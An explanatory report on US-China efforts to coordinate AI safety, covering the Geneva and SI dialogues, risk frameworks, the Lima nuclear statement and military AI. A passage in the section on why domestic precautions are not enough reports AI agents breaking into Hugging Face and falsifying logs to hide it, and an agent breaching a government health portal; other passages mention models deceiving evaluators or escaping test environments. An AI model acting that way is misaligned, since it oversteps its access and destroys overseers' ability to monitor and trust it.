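# US-China cooperation on AI safety standards and risk management: the first efforts and their results

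## What the two countries are trying to coordinate

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since November 2023 their governments have held talks on the dangers of AI, issued statements together and separately, and agreed to warn each other of serious accidents. Standards bodies, companies and scholars in both countries have worked on the same problems, sometimes jointly but more often separately. The two countries have no treaty on AI, and each keeps its own laws.

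Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, leads the talks for Washington. In a speech on 10 November 2026, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, he said the two governments should guard against shared risks, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command of the technology and alert each other to serious incidents. Beijing has been less specific. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, spoke of AI that benefits everyone and of a central role for the United Nations, in remarks that appear in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, noted in September that China had yet to publish a clear agenda, which left Washington to propose many of the topics.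 (Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.)

Outside experts disagree about how much to ask for. Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, argues that the two countries can do joint research, report incidents and test models together without shared laws. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two sides to exchange technical practices without trading concessions. They reject a more ambitious plan from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, to seek agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. President Donald Trump has sent mixed signals. After his September 2026 summit with President Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States would not slow its AI work or open it to China,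 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about them.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can lose the label within months as the frontier moves. Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was at the frontier in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call that announcement the turning point in the push to restart official talks. Chinese developers are close behind. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3.

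An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, used to judge its risk. For example, to learn whether a new model would help someone make a dangerous virus, a laboratory's testers might ask it a few hundred specialist questions and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. They might then spend some days trying to get past the model's refusals. This adversarial testing is called red-teaming.

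A technical standard is a published specification or procedure. In the virus case, it could set which questions to ask and how to score the answers, so that a laboratory in Shanghai and one in San Francisco get comparable results. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A risk management framework is broader and covers how an organisation identifies, assesses, reduces and monitors the risks of its AI systems. Here it would cover what score should worry the laboratory, who decides about release, and which safeguards to add first. Two countries could agree on how to run the test and still disagree on what to do about a bad score.

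Talks between the two countries are mainly of two kinds. In official (Track 1) dialogues, officials speak for their governments. In unofficial (Track 2) dialogues, the participants are scholars, scientists or former officials, and nothing they say binds anyone. If serving officials also attend, the dialogue is called Track 1.5. Unofficial dialogues can try out an idea before any government has to take a position on it. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US China AI dialogue* argues that the official and unofficial tracks can inform each other.

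After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the two readouts often differ. In September 2026 the two governments set up a new official dialogue. The White House named it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Xinhua, China's state news agency, used the term "AI" in its report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

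### The risks both governments name

Cyberattacks come up most often. A model that finds software flaws can help owners repair them, but it can also help intruders exploit them with less skill. Bessent has named the spread of cyber capabilities to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, as a subject for the talks. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary, classified process for testing frontier models, mainly for their cyber capabilities. China's clearest official list of dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). The framework's second version explicitly covers cyber misuse, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

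The fear about biological misuse is that a model will give someone who wants to make a pathogen the expertise they lack. Bessent has raised this risk alongside cyber weapons, and TC260 groups it with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Asia Society says these weapons may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to acquire them. Cyberattacks are a more awkward subject because American officials accuse China of hacking into US infrastructure.

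Loss of human control covers AI systems that act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. The worry has grown with the spread of agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs or using websites. Bessent has spoken of uncontrollable agents. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Chinese specialists have been more specific. The third version of the TC260 framework lists the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators or breaking out of test environments, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express.

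One government could also mistake the other's accident for an attack. In Xiao's scenario, an AI system gives a false warning or takes an action on a network that nobody ordered. The government on the receiving end has little time and even less information, already distrusts the other side, and retaliates. Neither government has published so full an account, but Bessent has said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and Beijing agreed to an incident channel, a bilateral line for warnings about serious AI incidents. This is decent evidence that both governments share the concern, though it is weaker than the evidence on cyber or biological misuse.

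A shared list can also hide a disagreement about remedies. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily interpret this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

### Why precautions at home are not enough

A government can test every model its own companies make and still be exposed to models from elsewhere, most obviously because models can be shared as files. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained numerical parameters, and anyone can then download, run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies or ensure that its safeguards stay in place. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open in this way. Chinese regulators cannot reach an American who runs a modified copy of one at home, and rules for American developers do not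 cover the model either.

Agents can also cross borders without anyone sending them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Xiao reports that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the agents. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. No Australian rule governed how OpenAI tested its systems in the United States.

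Keeping a dangerous model private does not protect everyone equally. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos with selected partners so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. By July 2026 the scheme included 150 organisations across 15 countries, but none was Chinese. If attackers later obtain a similar model, Chinese networks may have more unrepaired flaws than American ones. A pathogen would threaten the two countries more equally, since an outbreak that begins in one can reach the other regardless of what the second country's laboratories had done.

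### Who handles AI in Washington and Beijing

Neither country has a single agency in charge of AI safety. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that few people have both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to give orders.

In Washington, the White House sets policy. Its National Security Council led the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, together with the State Department, which has an arms control bureau. The Treasury now has the lead, although AI is not its usual business, because the AI talks grew out of trade negotiations with China that Trump had assigned to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* describes how Treasury officials prepared the May 2026 summit in Beijing and put AI threats from non-state actors on its agenda.

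The Commerce Department has most of the US government's technical knowledge about AI and also controls exports of AI chips. It houses the government's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let CAISI evaluate their advanced models under voluntary agreements, but CAISI cannot stop a release. The Energy Department specializes more narrowly in nuclear and radiological risks. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

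China's Foreign Ministry represents the country in international AI talks and led the delegation to Geneva, but it lacks the rank to direct the ministries that run AI policy at home. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and algorithms. It requires companies to register generative AI services and developers of large language models to undergo security assessments. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. All three took part in the 2024 talks in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

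The vice premiers rank above the ministries. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology, Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and He Lifeng runs the trade negotiations with the United States. He Lifeng also leads the new AI dialogue opposite Bessent, under the two countries' existing trade consultations, as China's Commerce Ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both lead negotiators are therefore economic officials who must bring in technical experts from other bodies.

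China has no close equivalent of CAISI to supply them. The nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country abroad on AI safety. The network doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do.

### Five questions about results

An effort of this kind can succeed in one sense and fail in another. It helps to put five questions to each one separately:

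1. Did the two sides meet?
2. Did they agree a text?
3. Did they build something that operates?
4. Did anyone use it?
5. Did anyone act differently because of it?

After the two leaders met in September 2026, both governments announced, in nearly the same words, that they had agreed to establish the incident channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version. The answer to the first two questions is therefore yes. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The agreed wording does not show that anyone is in place to receive a warning.

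It is hardest to establish whether anyone acted differently, because governments often promise what they already meant to do. In a 2024 statement, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but MacCarthy and Schonander say that neither country's policy depended on the other's agreement.

### Main events, November 2023 to November 2026

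| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, meeting in California, agree to hold government talks on AI |
| 21 March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a US-led resolution on safe AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials hold the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva |
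| 1 July 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a China-led resolution on building AI capacity |
| September 2024 | TC260 issues the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | The International Network of AI Safety Institutes starts work without China |
| January 2025 | Trump returns to office; the Geneva talks do not resume |
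| February 2025 | Chinese institutions unveil CnAISDA around the Paris AI Action Summit |
| 15 September 2025 | TC260 issues version 2.0 of its framework |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos and withholds it from the public |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to start an official AI dialogue |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an executive order on testing frontier models |
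| 20–23 September 2026 | Teams under Bessent and He hold the first session of the new dialogue during trade talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington; the two governments announce the SI Dialogue and the incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; a US rule tightening China's access to AI chips takes effect |
| 20 November 2026 | Trump announces "joint guardrails" on AI |
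| 27 November 2026 | Scheduled date of the next session of the SI Dialogue, according to UDN |

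## The first official talks, 2023 to 2025

The Biden administration held one official meeting on AI with China, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It took six months to arrange and lasted a day. The channel lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### What the presidents agreed at Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. AI was one of the smaller items on the agenda. *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* (Chalfant, 2023) listed it after agreements to curb fentanyl and to restore military communications.

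Both governments announced talks on AI, but only the White House said they would address risk and safety. Its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the two presidents wanted government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" among areas for dialogue and cooperation, without mentioning risk or safety. Foreign Minister Wang Yi, briefing reporters after the meeting, placed the AI talks under global governance, alongside climate change, according to the ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes Reached* (2023).

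Xi also complained at Woodside that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were stifling China's technological progress, and he asked Biden to start lifting the sanctions. The Chinese side raised the complaint again in Geneva.

Neither readout specified who would attend the talks. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) pointed out that Beijing had sent mixed signals about which agency would lead. The Cyberspace Administration had written most of China's AI rules, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to the British AI summit two weeks earlier. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan advised Washington to find out what each agency wanted and could do, and to exchange practices with the Chinese before seeking binding agreements.

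The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) says that at Woodside, Xi and Wang seemed serious about setting up a "red phone" for AI emergencies. Neither government mentioned an emergency line in 2023.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed the planned AI talks with Wang in Bangkok in January 2024, during more than 12 hours of meetings over two days. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024), a senior American official said afterwards that the AI talks would probably take place in the spring, but could not give a date. The working group on narcotics, which the presidents had agreed to at the same summit, was due to start within days.

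### What each side brought to Geneva

The Americans set narrow limits before the talks. Senior officials told reporters that the talks would cover risk and safety, mainly of advanced systems, and military and national security uses of AI. They ruled out joint research, and Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quotes them as saying that policies to protect American technology were "not up for negotiation". They still thought it worth opening a channel of communication. Each side was to explain what it meant by "risk" and "safety", according to SCMP's *US and China set for first high-level talks on artificial intelligence*, and the Americans expected no joint statement.

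China's Foreign Ministry described a looser agenda and said both sides had agreed to it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left China free to raise export controls, which the United States had already refused to negotiate.

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Chhabra handled technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the Cyberspace Administration, the science and industry ministries, the National Development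 and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The governments published separate accounts of the day. The table compares the White House readout with the Chinese one, which Geopolitechs translated in full.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
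| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern |
| International rules | Build a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the United Nations the leading role; form a widely accepted framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | American restrictions and pressure on AI |
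| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The American complaint about China's misuse of AI was vague. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the National Security Council's spokesperson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant. The article mentioned China's digital surveillance as background, and Geopolitechs guesses that the Americans had surveillance, disinformation and human rights in mind.

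The actions China was complaining about are easier to identify. Washington had revised its controls on advanced chips several times in the previous 18 months, and in August 2023 Biden had ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI. Beijing's own English wording was harsher than the translation above. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) uses the phrase "restrictions and repression".

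The complaint also affected how the Chinese viewed the rest of the American agenda. When a government is already cutting off a rival's supply of chips, its proposal to discuss the dangers of advanced AI can look like another way to slow that rival down. Sullivan acknowledged this two years later in the Los Angeles Times, saying that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". The American concerns may still have been sincere, but Washington had offered nothing that might have reassured Beijing of that.

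The meeting ended without a joint statement, a cooperation project or any agreed rules. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that this was expected, and by the Americans' stated aims the meeting was not a failure. The lack of a date for a second round was a worse sign, because a single day of talks does little to establish a channel.

### Did the wrong people meet?

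Many American analysts say the two delegations talked past each other in Geneva because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives this account, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, who think the mismatch is why the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

The attendance lists only partly support the usual account. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, but it included the regulator that writes China's AI rules and the two ministries that deal with AI research and industry. Chhabra and Center were policy officials, and Project Syndicate describes both as working mainly on emerging-technology policy. The Commerce Department housed the new US AI Safety Institute, yet neither readout mentions anyone from it. Asia Society nearly contradicts the usual account, saying that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva and that generalists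 from the diplomatic and National Security Council staffs ran the channel.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the delegations included people who could discuss how to test a model. The readouts list only the heads of the delegations, and knowing which agency sent a delegate is not enough to judge that person's technical knowledge.

The two governments' different purposes explain more. Geopolitechs infers from China's choice of lead department that Beijing saw the talks as another way to steady relations with Washington, like earlier climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If this inference is right, sending a few more Chinese engineers would not have helped much, because they would have had the same instructions. Better-matched experts could still be useful in a later round, once both governments want a technical discussion.

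### What the Americans remembered

Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Those high hopes seem somewhat at odds with the briefings before the meeting, in which officials had promised only an exchange of views. Perhaps the officials were playing down their expectations in public, or perhaps the disappointment grew in hindsight.

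Two named officials disagree about why the Chinese reacted as they did. Sullivan, who oversaw the policy but did not lead the delegation, thinks they meant what they said. In his view, Beijing was focused on using AI in factories and services and was less preoccupied than Washington with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Loss of control therefore seemed abstract and not very relevant to the Chinese.

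Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested in AGI or so ignorant of its risks. He says China fell behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice, and points out that leading Chinese developers have complained openly about the shortage. He also wants the United States to approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations". According to the newspaper, the suspicion behind this is that Beijing may plead weakness to win concessions, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

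Remler's evidence is about what Chinese technologists said around 2026. It makes it less likely that China's whole industry was indifferent to AGI, but it cannot show what Foreign Ministry officials believed in May 2024. The Chinese readout gives more space to global governance and American restrictions than to any particular danger, which fits Sullivan's reading but would also fit a deliberate bargaining position. Both men could be partly right, because a delegation may find a risk far-fetched and still see an advantage in saying so.

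Some facts about this closed meeting are fairly well established. The two governments' lists of the agencies present match, and each government published its own complaint. The Chinese readout also confirms that export controls came up, though not how soon or for how long. The only evidence of how the other delegation replied, and of whether anyone left with a different view, is what a few participants remember. Sullivan and Remler are both American and served in the administration that arranged the talks.

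### What Geneva changed

There is little sign that the Geneva talks changed what either government did. Neither government promised in its readout to test a model, share a method or change a rule, so there was nothing specific to carry out.

The best candidate for a result of the Geneva dialogue is the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, aisafetychina credits the dialogue with producing a later agreement. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls the Lima statement the presidents' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. Geneva may have helped by getting officials used to the subject. But neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons, and Sullivan and Wang had a separate channel that could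 have led to the Lima statement anyway.

Sullivan argues that even modest talks are worthwhile because nothing can replace direct contact between governments. The single meeting in Geneva is not much of a test of that claim. When talks revived in 2026, American analysts repeatedly cited Geneva as a reason to choose the delegations more carefully, though that may be slightly the wrong lesson.

### Why there was no second round

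The two governments were still discussing AI in late August 2024, when Sullivan visited Wang in Beijing. This time the Chinese summary was more specific. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) refers only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Both summaries include a planned call between military commanders, so the officials could agree on concrete follow-up when they wanted to.

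Biden stayed in office for another five months without a second round of talks. By January 2025 the channel had already been idle for eight months, so the change of president cannot be the whole explanation. A US election had taken up part of that time, and Beijing had little reason to commit to a dialogue with an administration that might soon leave office.

The Trump administration did not continue the dialogue. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to do so, but that its approach was "far more laissez-faire" and it did not seem particularly interested. Sullivan is not a neutral witness, but other evidence supports his account. Geopolitechs describes Washington as lukewarm about safety talks in this period, with most bargaining over AI focused on chips and computing power. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington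 think tank, told the newspaper that American policymakers saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. As late as May 2026, he found almost no support among them for formal talks with China on governing AI.

Center's post at the State Department did not survive the transition, according to Asia Society. The organization argues that the channel collapsed mainly because generalists had run it and no institution with technical knowledge and authority backed it. That probably explains why nobody kept the talks going by default, but it is less convincing as the main cause. The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, yet the talks still lapsed, and a White House that wanted them could have appointed someone else to lead them.

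Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time since Trump's return to office. They spent most of the meeting on trade, including tariffs, rare earths and soybeans. According to the Chinese summary, Xi named AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation, along with fighting money laundering and infectious diseases, and called for more contact between the relevant departments. Trump told reporters that the two had discussed chips, and that China would talk to the American chipmaker Nvidia about buying them. Neither government announced that the Geneva talks would resume. Xi went on to the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, where he promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Official talks on AI safety remained suspended until May 2026, when the two presidents agreed in Beijing to restart them.

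## Human control of nuclear weapons and military decisions

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Peru. Both governments afterwards put on record that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Bessent described a much wider understanding between Trump and Xi, about military decisions in general. The evidence for this understanding is his account in a television interview.

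### What the two presidents said in Lima

Biden and Xi did not sign a joint text, but their governments published separate accounts that are almost identical on nuclear weapons. According to the White House, both presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same wording, except that the presidents "stressed" the need.

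The American readout also covered military AI more broadly, reporting that the leaders saw a need to weigh the risks carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout left this out, but less than four hours later China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a spokesperson's account that included it, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Beijing probably found the wording easy to accept, since its own December 2021 position paper for UN weapons talks had urged major countries to be prudent and responsible with military AI.

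Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement about nuclear weapons before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The statement came after Beijing suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of Chinese reluctance to discuss nuclear arms at all. In July 2026, Asia Society still considered the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

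### What the sentence leaves out

The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the many steps before and after it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes nuclear command, control and communications as a set of connected systems that watch for attacks, help with planning, manage the forces and carry orders. AI could do much of this work and still leave the final decision to a person.

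Early warning is probably the most serious omission. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. If an AI system combined all the sensor data and reported with high confidence that missiles were on their way, a president might have no other information about the attack when deciding whether to retaliate. That would still satisfy the Lima sentence, because a human would make the decision.

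RSIS warns that developers have little data on which to train or test such a system, so it could do well in simulations and fail in a real crisis. It also warns that an adversary could corrupt the training data, for instance to make the system ignore a particular threat, and that people might not notice until a crisis. These worries apply increasingly to China. The Pentagon has reported that China is working towards a posture in which it could launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the first enemy warhead lands. That would leave its leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

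The sentence on human control also does not cover planning or targeting. An AI program might select the targets and draw up the options presented to the president, and a human would still choose among them. Only the second sentence, on prudence, covers conventional weapons, and it is hard to name a weapon that would clearly violate it.

Neither government promised to let the other check anything, and verification would be difficult even if both wanted it. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to determine how much of a warning came from software. An inspector would need access to the launch systems that each country guards most closely.

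### Whether either side changed its policy

The United States already had a stricter policy than the one it agreed to in Lima. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" can extend this commitment to early warning and analysis. In October 2024, a month before Lima, the administration prohibited government agencies from using AI to remove that human.

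Members of both parties in Congress had also introduced a bill in 2023 to stop an autonomous system from launching a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The annual defense act that Biden signed in December 2024 included a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The act came five weeks after the Lima summit, but it continued an American debate that had begun well before then.

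China's 2021 paper called for weapon systems to remain under human control but contained no specific commitment on nuclear launch decisions. In May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would make nuclear launch decisions. China did so six months later, though in a narrower form than Washington's own policy.

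It is much less clear that China's nuclear forces did anything differently as a result. Chinese leaders have long kept nuclear weapons under tight central control, and they may have been describing what they already did. MacCarthy and Schonander still seem right that neither country's policy depended on the other's agreement. The statement may have some value, because a leader who wanted to delegate a launch decision to a machine would now have to break a public commitment. But neither country could easily find out whether the other had broken it.

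### How they voted at the United Nations

A year after the Lima statement, other countries used a UN General Assembly resolution proposed by Mexico, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), to ask the nuclear powers for more. The resolution took note of the Lima statement, encouraged others to make similar ones, and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that would by themselves start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

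The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it and China abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, as RSIS points out. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text took no account of how AI could improve nuclear command, and RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar.

Neither vote contradicts the Lima statement, since the resolution goes well beyond it. A government can insist that a human decides on a launch and still want AI to help detect an attack. But the objection suggests that both sides could accept the Lima sentence because it left them free to use AI in almost everything around the decision.

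The United States has changed its position on military AI in general more than China has. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that it supported a broad UN resolution in 2024, then voted against a similar one in November 2025. The American delegation warned that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". At that stage, 166 countries voted in favour, and only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting against. The resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) described as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

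### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences in 2023, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits' texts are not binding, but US and Chinese endorsements of them show how the two countries' positions have changed, especially when compared with their UN votes.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
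|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| February 2023 | US Political Declaration on military AI | Author | Did not endorse |
| December 2023 | First UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2025 | UN resolution on military AI, committee vote | Against | Did not vote against |
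| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Call to Action was the most general of the REAIM texts and the only one that both countries endorsed. The Blueprint gave more detail on what governments should do, and about 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

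China's absence from the REAIM texts seems more likely to reflect wariness of specific commitments in any forum than an objection to the venue. Beijing usually prefers the United Nations to conferences run by American allies, and in the Geneva talks of 2024 it asked for the UN to take the lead. But it also abstained on the UN resolution on nuclear command.

The first version of Washington's Political Declaration asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons, much as the Nuclear Posture Review did. The version that the State Department reissued in November 2023, with other countries' support, omitted that passage. So even the text that the United States shared with its partners was narrower than its own nuclear policy.

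The two countries also use different language about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive, revised in January 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper, China proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons by five features, including no human intervention during the whole task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon that can be switched off could therefore fall outside that definition. Both positions allow a good deal of autonomy in practice.

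### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, back in Washington, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI [AI] makes". In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A little later he spoke only of a "major military operation".

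If the agreement covers every military decision, it would be very strict. American warships carry Phalanx guns that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without someone approving each shot, which makes them fast. Requiring a person to take part in every such decision could make the guns useless, unless the sailor who switched them on counts as "involved".

If the agreement covers only *major* actions, it would not cover the guns or most of what happens in a war. A drone that selects and destroys one truck by itself is probably not carrying out a major action. A thousand such drones might be, though each would make only a small decision. Even one such decision can start a large conflict. If a Chinese drone fired on an American patrol aircraft over the South China Sea, both governments would be in a crisis before anyone had launched a major operation.

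The narrower reading fits American plans better. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills from June, meant to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI, have not passed. American officials have already boasted that AI helps them choose targets in the war in Iran, and at a 2025 parade China displayed drones designed to fly autonomously beside fighter jets, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026).

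Bessent argued that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". This is plausible for a decision to start a war, which leaders would want to make themselves anyway, but less so for decisions in battle, where speed is one of the main reasons to use AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. A commander who must wait for human approval gives up some of that advantage, and will want to know that the other side is waiting too.

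VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough.

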